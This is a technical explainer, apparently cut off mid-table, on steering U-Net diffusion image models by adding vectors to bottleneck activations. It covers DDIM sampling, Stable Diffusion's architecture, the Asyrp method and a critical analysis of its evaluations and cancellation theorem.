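# Steering U-Net diffusion models with added activation vectors: the bottleneck, the denoising steps and the skip connections

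## How does a U-Net diffusion model make an image, and where can a vector be added?

Activation addition, or steering, changes a neural network's output by adding a vector to its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. The network's weights don't change. Researchers use the technique on language models and on image generators, where a suitable vector can add a smile to a face. Most of the work on images concerns diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over many steps. In many of these models, each step runs a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image to a small block of numbers, the bottleneck, and then expands it again. In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2023) added vectors at the bottleneck and named the space of its activations h-space.

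### Noising and denoising

Training begins with the opposite of generation. Take a clean image $x_0$ and mix it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, which is one random number (mean 0, variance 1) for each colour value of each pixel. At step $t$ the mixture is

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon .$$

The coefficient $a_t$ falls from almost 1 at $t=1$ to almost 0 at $t=T$, and the list of its values is the noise schedule. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used $T=1000$ steps. The variance of the noise that a single step adds, $\beta_t$, rises in a straight line from 0.0001 to 0.02, and $a_t$ is the product of $(1-\beta_s)$ over all steps $s$ up to $t$. Multiplying this out gives a feel for the schedule. At $t=100$ the image has a coefficient of about 0.95 and the noise 0.32. By $t=500$ the figures are 0.28 and 0.96, so the picture is already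 mostly noise halfway through, and at $t=1000$ the image coefficient is about 0.006. (Notation differs between papers: Ho and colleagues write $\bar\alpha_t$ for this product and most later papers write $\alpha_t$. The letter $a_t$ keeps $\alpha$ free for the strength of a steering vector.)

The network, $\epsilon_\theta$, receives $x_t$ and the step number $t$ and has to output the noise. For each training example the procedure draws an image, a random step and fresh noise, then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the squared error

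$$\big\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\big\rVert^2 .$$

One set of weights serves all thousand steps. Once the network has supplied an estimate of the noise, the mixing formula has a single unknown left, and solving for it gives the predicted clean image, the network's current guess at the finished picture:

$$P_t = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{a_t}} .$$

To generate, one starts from pure noise $x_T$ and works down to $x_0$. The sampling rule that most steering papers build on comes from Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, and goes by the initials DDIM:

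$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{a_{t-1}}\;P_t + D_t, \qquad D_t = \sqrt{1-a_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

This is the mixing formula again, with the guess $P_t$ in place of the true image and the predicted noise in place of the true noise. Song and colleagues call the second part, $D_t$, the "direction pointing to $x_t$", since it leads back towards the noisy image the step started from. Recent papers such as *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) still use the same two labelled parts. Suppose a sampler jumps from $t=500$ to $t=480$ on the schedule above. The image $x_{500}$ equals 0.28 times the guess plus 0.96 times the predicted noise, and $x_{480}$ equals 0.31 times the same guess plus 0.95 times the same noise. Each step changes the proportions slightly, and then the network makes a new guess from the result. The predicted noise enters $P_t$ with a minus sign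 and $D_t$ with a plus sign, so changing it shifts the two parts in opposite directions. Kwon and colleagues built their method around this fact.

The full rule has a third term, fresh random noise of size $\sigma_t$, and a correspondingly smaller $D_t$. A parameter $\eta$ sets the size of the noise. Setting $\eta=1$ gives the random sampler of Ho and colleagues. Setting $\eta=0$ removes the fresh noise, so the starting noise $x_T$ alone determines the image. This helps in studying steering because an experimenter can run the sampler twice from the same $x_T$, once with the vector and once without, and know that the vector causes every difference between the two images. A random sampler allows the same comparison if the experimenter reuses the fresh noise at each step.

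DDIM can also skip steps. Song and colleagues sampled from a network with $T=1000$ in 10 to 1000 steps and measured the realism of the images by Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower is better. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pictures, the FID was 4.16 with 100 steps and 4.04 with 1000. They describe 20 to 100 steps as comparable in quality to 1000, but this fits the CelebA faces less well, where the FID was 6.53 with 100 steps and 3.51 with 1000. On CelebA, 20 DDIM steps (13.73) were about as good as 100 steps of the random sampler (13.93). Short and long runs from the same $x_T$ mostly share their high-level features and differ in detail.

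### Recovering the noise behind a real photograph

Editing a real photograph requires a starting noise from which the sampler would have produced it. DDIM inversion finds one by running the update in the other direction:

$$x_{t+1} = \sqrt{a_{t+1}}\;P_t + \sqrt{1-a_{t+1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

Inversion is approximate because an exact reversal would need the noise prediction at the noisier image $x_{t+1}$, which does not exist yet. Inversion uses the prediction at $x_t$ instead, and the resulting error shrinks as the steps get smaller. Song and colleagues inverted the CIFAR-10 test images and regenerated them. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the mean squared error per value was 0.014 with 10 steps in each direction, 0.0023 with 50, 0.0009 with 100 and 0.0001 with 1000. Taking square roots, the typical error falls from about 12 per cent of the brightness range with 10 steps to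 about 1 per cent with 1000. When a study inverts photographs in few steps, some of the error in its images therefore comes from the inversion rather than from the added vectors.

(Anyone reimplementing the method should take the inversion formula from Song and colleagues. The pseudocode in the appendix of Kwon and colleagues has a line at this point that does not invert the update. It looks like a misprint, since their reconstructions come out almost indistinguishable from the originals.)

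### One pass through the U-Net

The network $\epsilon_\theta$ passes the image through a series of feature maps. Each map is a grid of positions with a list of numbers, called channels, at each position. Kwon and colleagues give the sizes of these maps for a model that generates 256 × 256 faces in the style of CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits.

| Stage | Height × width × channels | Numbers in the map | Copied to the decoder |
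|---|---|---|---|
| Input $x_t$ | 256 × 256 × 3 | 196,608 | no |
| Encoder | 256 × 256 × 128 | 8,388,608 | yes |
| Encoder | 128 × 128 × 128 | 2,097,152 | yes |
| Encoder | 64 × 64 × 256 | 1,048,576 | yes |
| Encoder | 32 × 32 × 256 | 262,144 | yes |
| Encoder | 16 × 16 × 512 | 131,072 | yes |
| Encoder | 8 × 8 × 512 | 32,768 | yes |
| Bottleneck $h_t$ | 8 × 8 × 512 | 32,768 | feeds it directly |

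At the bottleneck, an 8 × 8 grid represents the whole image. Each position corresponds to a patch of 32 × 32 pixels and holds 512 numbers describing it. The decoder then goes back up through the encoder's resolutions and outputs a 256 × 256 × 3 map, the predicted noise.

Most of the computation takes place in residual blocks, short stacks of convolutions that add their result to their own input. A convolution computes each position of the new map from a small neighbourhood in the old one. The design of Ho and colleagues has two residual blocks at each resolution. It also uses self-attention, which lets every position in the map draw on every other, at the 16 × 16 resolution. Their face model has 114 million weights.

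Skip connections join the encoder to the decoder. At each resolution, the decoder concatenates the map from the previous block with the encoder's map of the same size, stacking their channels. At 8 × 8, for instance, the next decoder block receives 512 channels from the bottleneck and 512 from the encoder, or 1,024 in total. The bottleneck receives no skip connection, which is one reason Kwon and colleagues chose it.

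The network receives the step number $t$ separately from the image. Fixed sine and cosine functions turn $t$ into a vector, and every residual block adds a version of that vector to its features. The weights are the same at every step, so only $t$ and the image $x_t$ can make the network compute something different at $t=900$ than at $t=100$.

*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) defines h-space in the same way for a similar face model, as the bottleneck activations $h_T, \dots, h_1$ of all steps together. One image then corresponds to an array of size $T$ × 512 × 8 × 8, or nearly 33 million numbers for a thousand steps.

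### What Stable Diffusion adds

Unlike the face models above, which take no instructions, text-to-image models need a way to take in text. Stable Diffusion, the best-known text-to-image U-Net, also differs from the face models in other ways.

Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion work on a compressed image. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first trained an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. One compresses an image into a smaller grid, called the latent, and the other restores the image. They then trained the diffusion model on latents. In Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, each side of the latent is an eighth as long as the image's, so a 512 × 512 image becomes a 64 × 64 grid. All the formulas above hold with the latent in place of the pixels. The predicted clean image $P_t$ is then a predicted clean latent,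 which has to be decompressed before it can be viewed. Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections in Stable Diffusion*, describe the U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 as four encoder blocks, a bottleneck and four decoder blocks, with three skip connections from each encoder block, twelve in all.

The prompt goes through a text encoder, a separate network that turns it into a list of vectors, roughly one for each word or piece of a word. Those vectors reach the image features through cross-attention:

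$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V .$$

Three learned matrices produce a query (a row of $Q$) from each position in the feature map, and a key (a row of $K$) and a value (a row of $V$) from each text vector. The length of a query is $d$. The product $QK^{\top}$ scores every position against every text vector, and the softmax turns each position's scores into weights that sum to one. The position then receives the weighted average of the values. An area of the picture that is turning into a dog can therefore draw mainly on the vector for "dog". According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), Stable Diffusion 1 adds the step number in the residual blocks and brings in the text through cross-attention. The middle block also contains cross-attention, so Stable Diffusion's bottleneck activations already depend on the prompt before anyone adds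 a vector.

Cross-attention alone tends to follow a prompt only loosely, and in practice nearly everyone strengthens it with classifier-free guidance. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train one network to work both with and without a condition $c$ (a class label in their experiments, a prompt in Stable Diffusion) by replacing the condition with an empty one in a random fraction of the training examples. When generating, they run the network both ways at every step and combine the outputs:

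$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t).$$

Many papers and programs use a guidance scale $s$ instead, as *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) does:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\big),$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt. The two rules are the same with $s = 1+w$. Schaerf and colleagues, for example, generate at $s=7.5$, which is $w=6.5$ in the first notation. If the network's predictions were exact, the difference in the brackets would point, up to a scaling factor, along the change to $x_t$ that most raises or lowers the probability of $c$ given the image, and guidance would move the image towards the higher probability. Ho and Salimans are careful to add that the outputs of a real network need not be the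 gradient of anything, so this is the inspiration for the rule and no proof of it. Empirically, a larger $w$ buys fidelity to the condition at the price of variety among the images.

With guidance, each step consists of two passes, and the experimenter has to decide which of them gets the vector. Suppose the vector shifts the network's output by $\delta$. If only the pass with the prompt gets it, the combined prediction moves by $s\delta$, which is $7.5\delta$ at the usual setting. If both passes get it and both shift by $\delta$, the difference in the brackets does not change, so the combined prediction moves by only $\delta$. Two studies can therefore use the same vector at the same reported strength but shift the prediction by quite different amounts.

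### Adding the vector

Activation addition replaces the activation $h$ of a chosen layer with

$$h' = h + \alpha v ,$$

where $v$ is a direction of the same shape as $h$ and the number $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the opposite way. At the bottleneck of the face model $v$ has 32,768 entries. It can be the same at every step or differ from step to step, and the editing window, the range of steps in which the sampler adds it, can cover the whole run or a part of it. Haas and colleagues write the strength as $\gamma$, and Kwon and colleagues write $\Delta h_t$ for the whole added term.

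Consider what follows at a single step. The encoder computes its feature maps and $h_t$ from $x_t$ as usual. The decoder then combines the altered bottleneck with the unaltered encoder maps and puts out a somewhat different noise prediction, which leads to a different $x_{t-1}$. At the next step the encoder starts from that changed image. From the second edited step onwards, then, even the features in the skip connections bear traces of the edit, although nobody has touched them. (Haas and colleagues use the altered prediction in both $P_t$ and $D_t$. Kwon and colleagues use it only in $P_t$, which costs them a second pass of the U-Net.)

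Steering a diffusion model differs from steering a language model in two ways. First, a diffusion model reworks the whole image at every step, whereas a language model adds one token per pass and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. Generating an image takes 25 to 1000 steps, according to Rombach and colleagues. The vector's effects accumulate on the same image, so the right strength depends on the number of steps. Kwon and colleagues find their directions with 40 steps and generate with 1000, so they multiply each addition by 40/1000 to keep the total constant.

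The second difference is that a U-Net's skip connections carry activations past the bottleneck to later layers. In a transformer language model, every layer reads from a running sum, the residual stream, and adds its result back to it. Researchers usually add the vector to this stream, and if they do so at every token position, the later layers have only the altered sum to work from. In a U-Net, the output also depends on what bypasses the bottleneck, so Haas and colleagues write it as $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, h_t)$, a function of both the noisy image and the bottleneck activations. When they swapped the bottleneck activations of two faces, features such as gender switched between the images but the backgrounds stayed the same. Counting one copy per resolution, the face model's skip connections carry about 12 million numbers, compared with 33 thousand at the bottleneck. These counts are a poor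 measure of influence, since many of the skip-connection numbers may encode fine texture, but a vector added at the bottleneck clearly controls only part of the image.

### How studies score an edit

FID compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. It runs both sets through Inception, an image classifier, and measures how much the mean and covariance of the resulting features differ. The score depends on which real images are used. For example, the CIFAR-10 model of Ho and colleagues scored 3.17 against the training set and 5.24 against the test set.

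LPIPS measures the distance between two images using the features of a vision network, and is meant to track how different the images look to people. A low value means that an edit preserved the original, so a vector with no effect would get the best possible score, zero.

CLIP is a pair of networks trained to match pictures with captions by placing both in a shared space. CLIP similarity is the cosine of the angle between an image and a text in that space. A directional version compares the change from the original image to the edited one with the change in text from, say, "face" to "smiling face". Kwon and colleagues also optimise their directions for this directional similarity, so a good score on it partly reflects that optimisation.

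Fairness discrepancy is the distance between the proportions the experimenter wants in a batch of images, such as half women and half men, and the proportions a classifier finds. A perfect match scores zero.

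## What happened when vectors were first added to the bottleneck?

Kwon and colleagues wanted diffusion models to have a latent space with meaningful directions, like that of generative adversarial networks (GANs), an earlier kind of image generator. A GAN turns a single latent vector into a picture in one pass, and moving that vector in a fixed direction can make a face smile or grow older. GANs handle real photographs poorly, because it is hard to find a latent vector that reproduces a given photograph. DDIM inversion largely solves that problem for diffusion models, but Kwon and colleagues knew of no such space inside a trained diffusion model. To edit an image, people either trained a classifier on noisy images and followed its gradient at each step, or fine-tuned the whole network separately for each attribute.

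Kwon and colleagues' own method keeps the weights frozen and adds a term $\Delta h_t$ to the bottleneck. They call it the asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp ("reverse process" is the usual name for the denoising run). They presented it in a talk at the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations, which ranked the paper in its top 25 per cent.

### Training an edit from two phrases

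The user describes the edit with a pair of phrases, such as "face" and "smiling face". Training then maximises the directional CLIP similarity. With $\Delta T$ for the difference between the CLIP vectors of the two phrases and $\Delta I$ for the difference between those of the two pictures, the loss is

$$L_{\text{dir}} = 1-\frac{\Delta I\cdot\Delta T}{\lVert\Delta I\rVert\,\lVert\Delta T\rVert}.$$

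A simpler loss would compare the edited picture directly with the phrase "smiling face". Earlier work on GANs had found that this tends to push different images towards the same result, and that comparing the change in the picture with the change in the text avoids the problem.

The pictures that go into CLIP are predicted clean images, one computed with the added term and one without. Every denoising step supplies such a pair, so training doesn't have to run the remaining steps and differentiate through all of them. The full loss at a step is

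$$L=\lambda_{\text{CLIP}}\,L_{\text{dir}}+\lambda_{\text{recon}}\,\big|P_t^{\text{edit}}-P_t^{\text{source}}\big| .$$

The second part penalises any change to the picture, wanted or not. Kwon and colleagues set its weight to three times the CLIP similarity of the two phrases, so that edits between less similar phrases can change the picture more. This weight is about 2.7 for a smile and 2.0 for a face in the style of a Pixar film. The CLIP weight is 0.8 for most edits of faces and between 1.5 and 2 for dogs.

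Kwon and colleagues tried optimising $\Delta h_t$ directly, as a separate block of 32,768 numbers for each step. This worked, but it took many iterations and each step needed its own learning rate. For nearly all their experiments they instead trained a small network, $f_t$, which takes the bottleneck activations and the step number and outputs $\Delta h_t$. It consists of two 1 × 1 convolutions with 512 channels, with a normalisation and a nonlinearity between them. A 1 × 1 convolution applies the same weights to each of the 64 positions of the bottleneck separately. The two convolutions have about half a million weights, compared with 114 million in the face model of Ho and colleagues.

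Asyrp normally adds the output of $f_t$, which can differ for every image and every step, rather than a fixed vector. A separate test suggests that a fixed vector would also work. Kwon and colleagues averaged the outputs of $f_t$ over 20 images and added the average to other images. The results were almost identical for edits that stay within the kind of picture the model was trained on, such as making a face smile. Averaging over the steps as well also gave similar results. Small differences appeared for edits that go beyond the training pictures, such as turning a face into a Neanderthal's, so they kept $f_t$.

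Training starts by inverting 1,000 images in 40 steps each. For each image, the procedure denoises two copies from the same noise, one edited and one unedited. At every step in the range to be edited, it computes the loss from the two predicted clean images, adjusts $f_t$, and moves both copies to the next step. One pass through the 1,000 images is enough and takes about 20 minutes on three RTX 3090 graphics cards. Generating an edited image takes about 1.5 seconds with 40 steps or 40 seconds with 1,000 steps. *Self-Attention Decomposition For Training Free Diffusion Editing* (2025) lists a much longer editing time for Asyrp, 475 seconds, so the time evidently depends a good deal on the set-up.

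The training images can be real photographs or images the model generates from random noise. Kwon and colleagues used photographs when the edit should preserve the person's identity. They used generated images for edits like "zombie" because these allowed larger changes, although they also altered the content more easily.

The experiments used published weights for three network designs, covering five image collections: DDPM++ for CelebA-HQ faces, LSUN churches and LSUN bedrooms, iDDPM for AFHQ dogs, and ADM for the painted portraits of MetFaces. Some edits produced images that the models were unlikely to have learned from their training data. The church model produced department stores and factories, and the dog model produced smiling poodles. The face model turned photographs into Pixar characters and into portraits in the style of Modigliani.

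### What the added vectors did

Kwon and colleagues claim that h-space has several properties, and they tested each one separately. As a control, they optimised a shift with the same loss in the space of the network's noise predictions, which they call ε-space.

Kwon and colleagues first optimised $\Delta h_t$ to make one face smile. Adding the same values to other faces made them smile too. Even in the best example they could find, a shift optimised in ε-space made its own image smile only slightly and distorted the other images. A likely reason is that a shift in ε-space has an entry for every colour value of every pixel, so it can fit details of the one face it came from. The bottleneck has only an 8 × 8 grid, so a shift there is less able to fit such details.

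Multiplying $\Delta h_t$ by a number between 0 and 1 gave a weaker smile, and larger multiples gave a stronger one. Negative multiples removed an existing smile. This result is more informative than the positive multiples because $f_t$ was trained only to increase smiling. If $f_t$ had just learned an activation pattern that happens to trigger a smile, there would be no reason for the negative of that pattern to remove one.

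Vectors for different attributes can also be summed. Kwon and colleagues combined "young", "sad" and "Neanderthal" in pairs and all three together, and each result showed the combined attributes. They also made a grid of images with positive and negative amounts of "smiling" along one side and "young" along the other, and the images varied in both attributes at once.

Kwon and colleagues then replaced the smile vector with random ones. A random vector of the same length barely changed the image, which rules out the explanation that adding any vector of that length at the bottleneck changes the expression. Random vectors three times as long produced various changes, but the images still looked realistic. In ε-space, random shifts as long as the smile shift ruined the picture. Haas and colleagues ran a similar comparison, with random vectors as long as the meaningful directions they had found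 by their own method. These also caused only minor changes at first, but at larger scales the images degraded rapidly. Random vectors at the bottleneck therefore seem to ruin the image only beyond a certain length, which Kwon and colleagues' tripled vectors apparently did not reach.

Nearly all of this evidence is example images rather than measurements, and most of the examples are faces, cropped and aligned in the same way. A vector's effect was less consistent across images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs of a thousand kinds of object. Kwon and colleagues found that images of a single orange, a pile of oranges and a sliced orange needed different directions, so they had to gather similar images before they could train an edit.

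Later measurements also qualify the claim that the added vectors preserve the image. In *CASL*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) scaled Asyrp's smile direction from −2 to 2. The smile grew, but the person's identity, hairstyle and apparent gender changed too. They measured identity with ArcFace, a face-recognition network that gives a similarity near 1 for two pictures of the same person. Photographs that they inverted and regenerated without an edit scored 0.94 against the originals, while those with Asyrp's smile edit scored 0.24. Their own method, which builds the edit from a few features of a sparse autoencoder, scored 0.57. Its CLIP score for "smiling" was the same as Asyrp's (0.192), so a weaker smile probably doesn't account for the difference.

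Asyrp did better on a measure of precision that He and colleagues designed themselves. The measure uses a classifier's scores to divide the change in the target attribute by the average change in other attributes. For smiles, Asyrp scored 3.2, compared with 4.5 for their method and between 0.9 and 3.4 for four other editing methods. The values vary widely from image to image, with standard deviations around 2 for the best methods. So Asyrp's smile vector mostly changes the smile, at least among the labelled attributes, but it can turn the face into somebody else's.

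Plain addition may itself be part of the problem. As Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GeoNaviDiff*, point out, adding a vector to the bottleneck usually changes the length of $h_t$:

$$\lVert h_t+\lambda\Delta h_t\rVert^2=\lVert h_t\rVert^2+2\lambda\langle h_t,\Delta h_t\rangle+\lambda^2\lVert\Delta h_t\rVert^2 .$$

Adding $\Delta h_t$ lengthens $h_t$ even when the two are perpendicular and the middle term is zero. If $\Delta h_t$ is half as long as $h_t$, the increase is 12 per cent. In an unedited run, the length of the bottleneck activations correlates with the size of the features in the skip connections, and earlier work had found that breaking this relation produces visible artefacts. Sun and colleagues therefore rotate $h_t$ towards the target and keep its length constant. On FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, they report an FID of 26.8, compared with 53.9 for Asyrp. Their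 method also takes its directions from a GAN and computes them from a parallel, unedited run, so the constant length may not account for all of the improvement.

### Why the bottleneck and not another layer?

A U-Net has many layers that could receive a vector. Kwon and colleagues numbered them in the order they run, with the bottleneck as layer 8, and trained a version of $f_t$ for each. They tuned the two loss weights separately for each layer to keep the comparison fair.

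| Layer | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Hardly any visible change |
| 7 | The desired change, but good loss weights were hard to find |
| 8 (bottleneck) | The desired change, with the best results |
| 9 | The desired change, but good loss weights were hard to find |
| 10 and later | Severe artefacts |

The researchers had expected adding vectors to the bottleneck to work best. It has the smallest grid, no skip connection feeds into it, and the whole decoder comes after it and can turn a change there into consistent pixels. The artefacts in the late layers fit this explanation, since few layers remain to blend in a vector added near the output. The weak results in the first six layers are harder to explain, because all the later layers could in principle respond.

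The sweep tested only one way of finding an edit, with a CLIP loss and a very small network, and relied on visual inspection of images that $f_t$ had seen in training. It is good evidence for choosing the bottleneck when training Asyrp, but it doesn't establish that the other layers contain no useful directions. A method that found its directions differently might avoid the same tuning problems.

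### The comparison with fine-tuning

Kwon and colleagues compared Asyrp with DiffusionCLIP, a 2021 method that uses CLIP to fine-tune the entire diffusion model for each edit. They showed 80 people 40 sets of images, each with the original, Asyrp's edit and DiffusionCLIP's edit. Participants chose which edit had better quality (defined as clear and less noisy), which showed the attribute more naturally, and which was better overall. The church images came in groups of four, and participants also chose the more diverse group. The table gives the share of choices that went to Asyrp.

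| Images | Quality | Attribute | Diversity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces: smiling, sad | 98.4% | 88.1% | – | 94.9% |
| Faces: Pixar, Neanderthal | 71.6% | 59.8% | – | 63.1% |
| Churches: department store, ancient, wooden | 73.2% | 71.8% | 87.5% | 76.8% |

Asyrp won every comparison with DiffusionCLIP, but its largest win is also the least reliable. In that row, the overall preference for Asyrp was 95 per cent, but DiffusionCLIP's developers had published no weights for "smiling" or "sad", so Kwon and colleagues trained those two models themselves. They say they tuned them carefully. In the other two rows, where they used the published weights, the overall preference for Asyrp was between 63 and 77 per cent.

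The difference in samplers may also explain some of the votes for "clear and less noisy". In the last part of each run, Asyrp switches from the deterministic sampler, DDIM, to a random one. Kwon and colleagues call this quality boosting, and their ablation shows that it clears up faint noise that DDIM leaves even in unedited images. They ran DiffusionCLIP from its official code, presumably without such a step. The votes on the attribute are better evidence about the added vector, and Asyrp's lead on those is smaller in every row.

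Automatic scores on 100 images per attribute suggest that the two methods change different things. Asyrp had the higher directional CLIP similarity for all eight attributes, including 0.92 against 0.81 for smiles. DiffusionCLIP mostly did better on segmentation consistency, which measures whether image regions (hair, skin, background and so on) stay where they were. For the Pixar edit it scored 90 per cent and Asyrp 77. Kwon and colleagues argue that Asyrp's lower score reflects well on it, because a proper Pixar face needs bigger eyes and a different head shape, whereas DiffusionCLIP mostly repaints colours and textures. Their example images support this reading, but the score can't distinguish shape changes that the edit requires from those it doesn't.

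They concede that DiffusionCLIP is better at changing the style of a whole picture. They write that Asyrp mainly edits attributes of the main object and seldom changes the overall style or the objects at the edge of the scene. The Modigliani and Pixar faces are only a partial exception, since a face fills most of a CelebA-HQ picture. This weakness fits a result from Haas and colleagues, who exchanged the bottleneck activations of two faces and saw that the backgrounds stayed the same. A vector added to the bottleneck can't easily change parts of the picture that the bottleneck doesn't control.

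### Does a shift cancel itself out?

The word "asymmetric" in the method's name refers to the sampling rule, in which the altered noise prediction enters $P_t$ but not $D_t$:

$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{a_{t-1}}\;P_t\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t\,|\,\Delta h_t)\big)+D_t\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big).$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta(x_t\,|\,\Delta h_t)$ is the prediction with $\Delta h_t$ added at the bottleneck. Kwon and colleagues justify the rule with a theorem, arguing that if the same shift enters both terms, its two effects cancel and the final image hardly changes. If that were true in general, plain activation addition, which changes the network's output wherever the sampler uses it, could not work in a diffusion model.

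The calculation for a single step is short. Let the vector change the noise prediction by $\delta$. The first term of the update, $\sqrt{a_{t-1}}P_t$, then changes by $-\sqrt{a_{t-1}}\sqrt{1-a_t}/\sqrt{a_t}$ times $\delta$, and $D_t$ changes by $\sqrt{1-a_{t-1}}$ times $\delta$. Together they move $x_{t-1}$ by $c_t\,\delta$, where

$$c_t=\sqrt{1-a_{t-1}}-\frac{\sqrt{a_{t-1}}\,\sqrt{1-a_t}}{\sqrt{a_t}} .$$

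Since $a_t=(1-\beta_t)\,a_{t-1}$, where $\beta_t$ is the variance of the noise that step $t$ adds in training, this is the same as

$$c_t=\frac{\sqrt{1-a_t-\beta_t}-\sqrt{1-a_t}}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\approx-\frac{\beta_t}{2\sqrt{1-a_t}} .$$

The approximation holds when $\beta_t$ is much smaller than $1-a_t$, as it is in all but the last few steps. Kwon and colleagues end the proof by remarking that $\beta_t is small and $c_t$ therefore negligible, and they give 0.001 as an example of the largest value of $\beta_t$. In the usual schedule, from Ho and colleagues, $\beta_t$ rises to 0.02 and has already reached 0.01 at $t=500$.

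Even so, the cancellation in a single step of that schedule is large. The first row of this table is for a single step at $t=500$, where $a_t$ is 0.0786 and $a_{t-1}$ is 0.0794. The second row is for a sampler that jumps 25 steps at once, so $a_{475}=0.1005$ replaces $a_{t-1}$. A run of 40 steps makes jumps of this size, and Kwon and colleagues train $f_t$ in that setting.

| Step | Change in the image, both terms shifted | Change in the image, only $P_t$ shifted |
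|---|---|---|
| 500 to 499 | −0.0053 δ | −0.965 δ |
| 500 to 475 | −0.137 δ | −1.086 δ |

In the single step, shifting only $P_t$ has about 180 times the effect of shifting both terms. With the 25-step jump, it has only 8 times the effect, so the effect of shifting both terms is not negligible.

There is a larger gap in the argument, and it affects short steps as much as long ones. The theorem bounds the change in one step, while the conclusion concerns the image at the end of hundreds of steps. To see how the small changes add up, it helps to use a form of the DDIM update that Song and colleagues give, in which one divides the image by $\sqrt{a_t}$:

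$$\frac{x_{t-1}}{\sqrt{a_{t-1}}}=\frac{x_t}{\sqrt{a_t}}+(r_{t-1}-r_t)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t),\qquad r_t=\sqrt{\frac{1-a_t}{a_t}} .$$

Now add the same $\delta$ to the prediction at every step from $t$ down to 1, and suppose for the moment that the network's own predictions stay as they were. The total change in the finished image is $\delta$ times the sum of all the differences $r_{t-1}-r_t$. In that sum each $r$ cancels against its neighbour, apart from the two at the ends:

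$$(r_{t-1}-r_t)+(r_{t-2}-r_{t-1})+\dots+(r_0-r_1)=r_0-r_t=-r_t ,$$

because $a_0=1$ and so $r_0=0$. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues $r_{500}$ is 3.42. A shift that moves the image by only 0.0053 δ in the first of 500 steps therefore moves it by 3.42 δ in the end. If the shift begins at $t=1000$, the total is 157 δ. Part of the growth comes from the sheer number of steps. The rest comes from the rescaling, since the sampler magnifies the image content as the noise goes down, and the 0.0053 at step 500 counts for 0.019 in the finished picture. Colour values run from −1 to 1 and the entries of the noise are typically of size 1, so a $\delta$ of 0.05 over the last 500 steps would move a pixel by 0.17, or about 9 per cent of the range.

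The network's predictions do change, because after one edited step it receives a slightly different image. At the opposite extreme from unchanged predictions, its noise estimate absorbs the accumulated displacement completely. If $x_t$ is off by $e$, the noise estimate rises by $e/\sqrt{1-a_t}$, and $P_t$ stays where it would have been without the displacement. Then $D_t$ passes on only $e\sqrt{1-a_{t-1}}/\sqrt{1-a_t}$, a little less than $e$. At the last step, however, $a_0=1$ and $D_t$ passes on none of the displacement that had built up until then. Only the last step's own shift of 0.01 δ remains.

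A real network will lie somewhere between 0.01 and 3.42, and its position should depend on what the displacement looks like. The experiment that Kwon and colleagues offer in support of their theorem is close to the lower extreme. They added random noise to the prediction in both terms, and the result looked identical to the unedited reconstruction. This is weak evidence about edits such as adding a smile, because the network has learned to remove random noise. A vector at the bottleneck that stands for a smile presumably changes the prediction in a structured way, around the mouth and cheeks, and a denoiser has learned to keep structure of that kind.

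Haas and colleagues put the altered prediction into both terms using meaningful vectors, and the edits worked. Asyrp made the same vector act more strongly, but once they adjusted the scale, the edits with and without it looked very similar. They compared the two rules for directions computed from a single image and for directions based on labelled examples. The comparison is by eye and covers only faces, so it could miss small differences in quality, but it is enough to refute the claim that a shift in both terms leaves the image unchanged.

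The symmetric rule also avoids Asyrp's second pass of the U-Net, which halves the computation if the vector is added at every step. Kwon and colleagues' own procedure edits only the noisier part of the run, so the saving is smaller. For a smile, that part is roughly the first 490 of 1,000 steps, so Asyrp takes about 1,490 passes, while the symmetric rule would take 1,000.

The two rules also differ in how the strength depends on the number of steps. If only $P_t$ receives the shift, each step moves the rescaled image by $-r_t\,\delta$, and the movements in neighbouring steps don't cancel. Under the same assumption of an unresponsive network, the total from $t=500$ onwards is about 25 δ in 20 steps and about 590 δ in 500 steps, so Kwon and colleagues have to shrink their vectors for longer runs. If both terms are shifted, the total is 3.42 δ for both run lengths, so a strength that suits a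 short run should roughly suit a long one.

Many later papers still use the asymmetric rule. *FLUID* (2025), which replaces the identity of a face to protect privacy, uses it, and Sun and colleagues repeat the cancellation argument when they introduce Asyrp. The rule does no harm beyond the extra computation, and with many short steps it gives a strong effect from a small vector. But strengths reported under the two rules are hard to compare, because by the single-step figures at $t=500$, the same vector can act 180 times as strongly on the next image when it enters only $P_t$.

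## How are the directions found?

Kwon and colleagues trained a separate network with CLIP for each attribute they wanted to edit. Other researchers have since found directions in h-space without CLIP, some without choosing an attribute beforehand. The table lists the main methods, with their inputs and outputs.

| Method | Needs | Yields |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Images with and without an attribute | One direction for that attribute |
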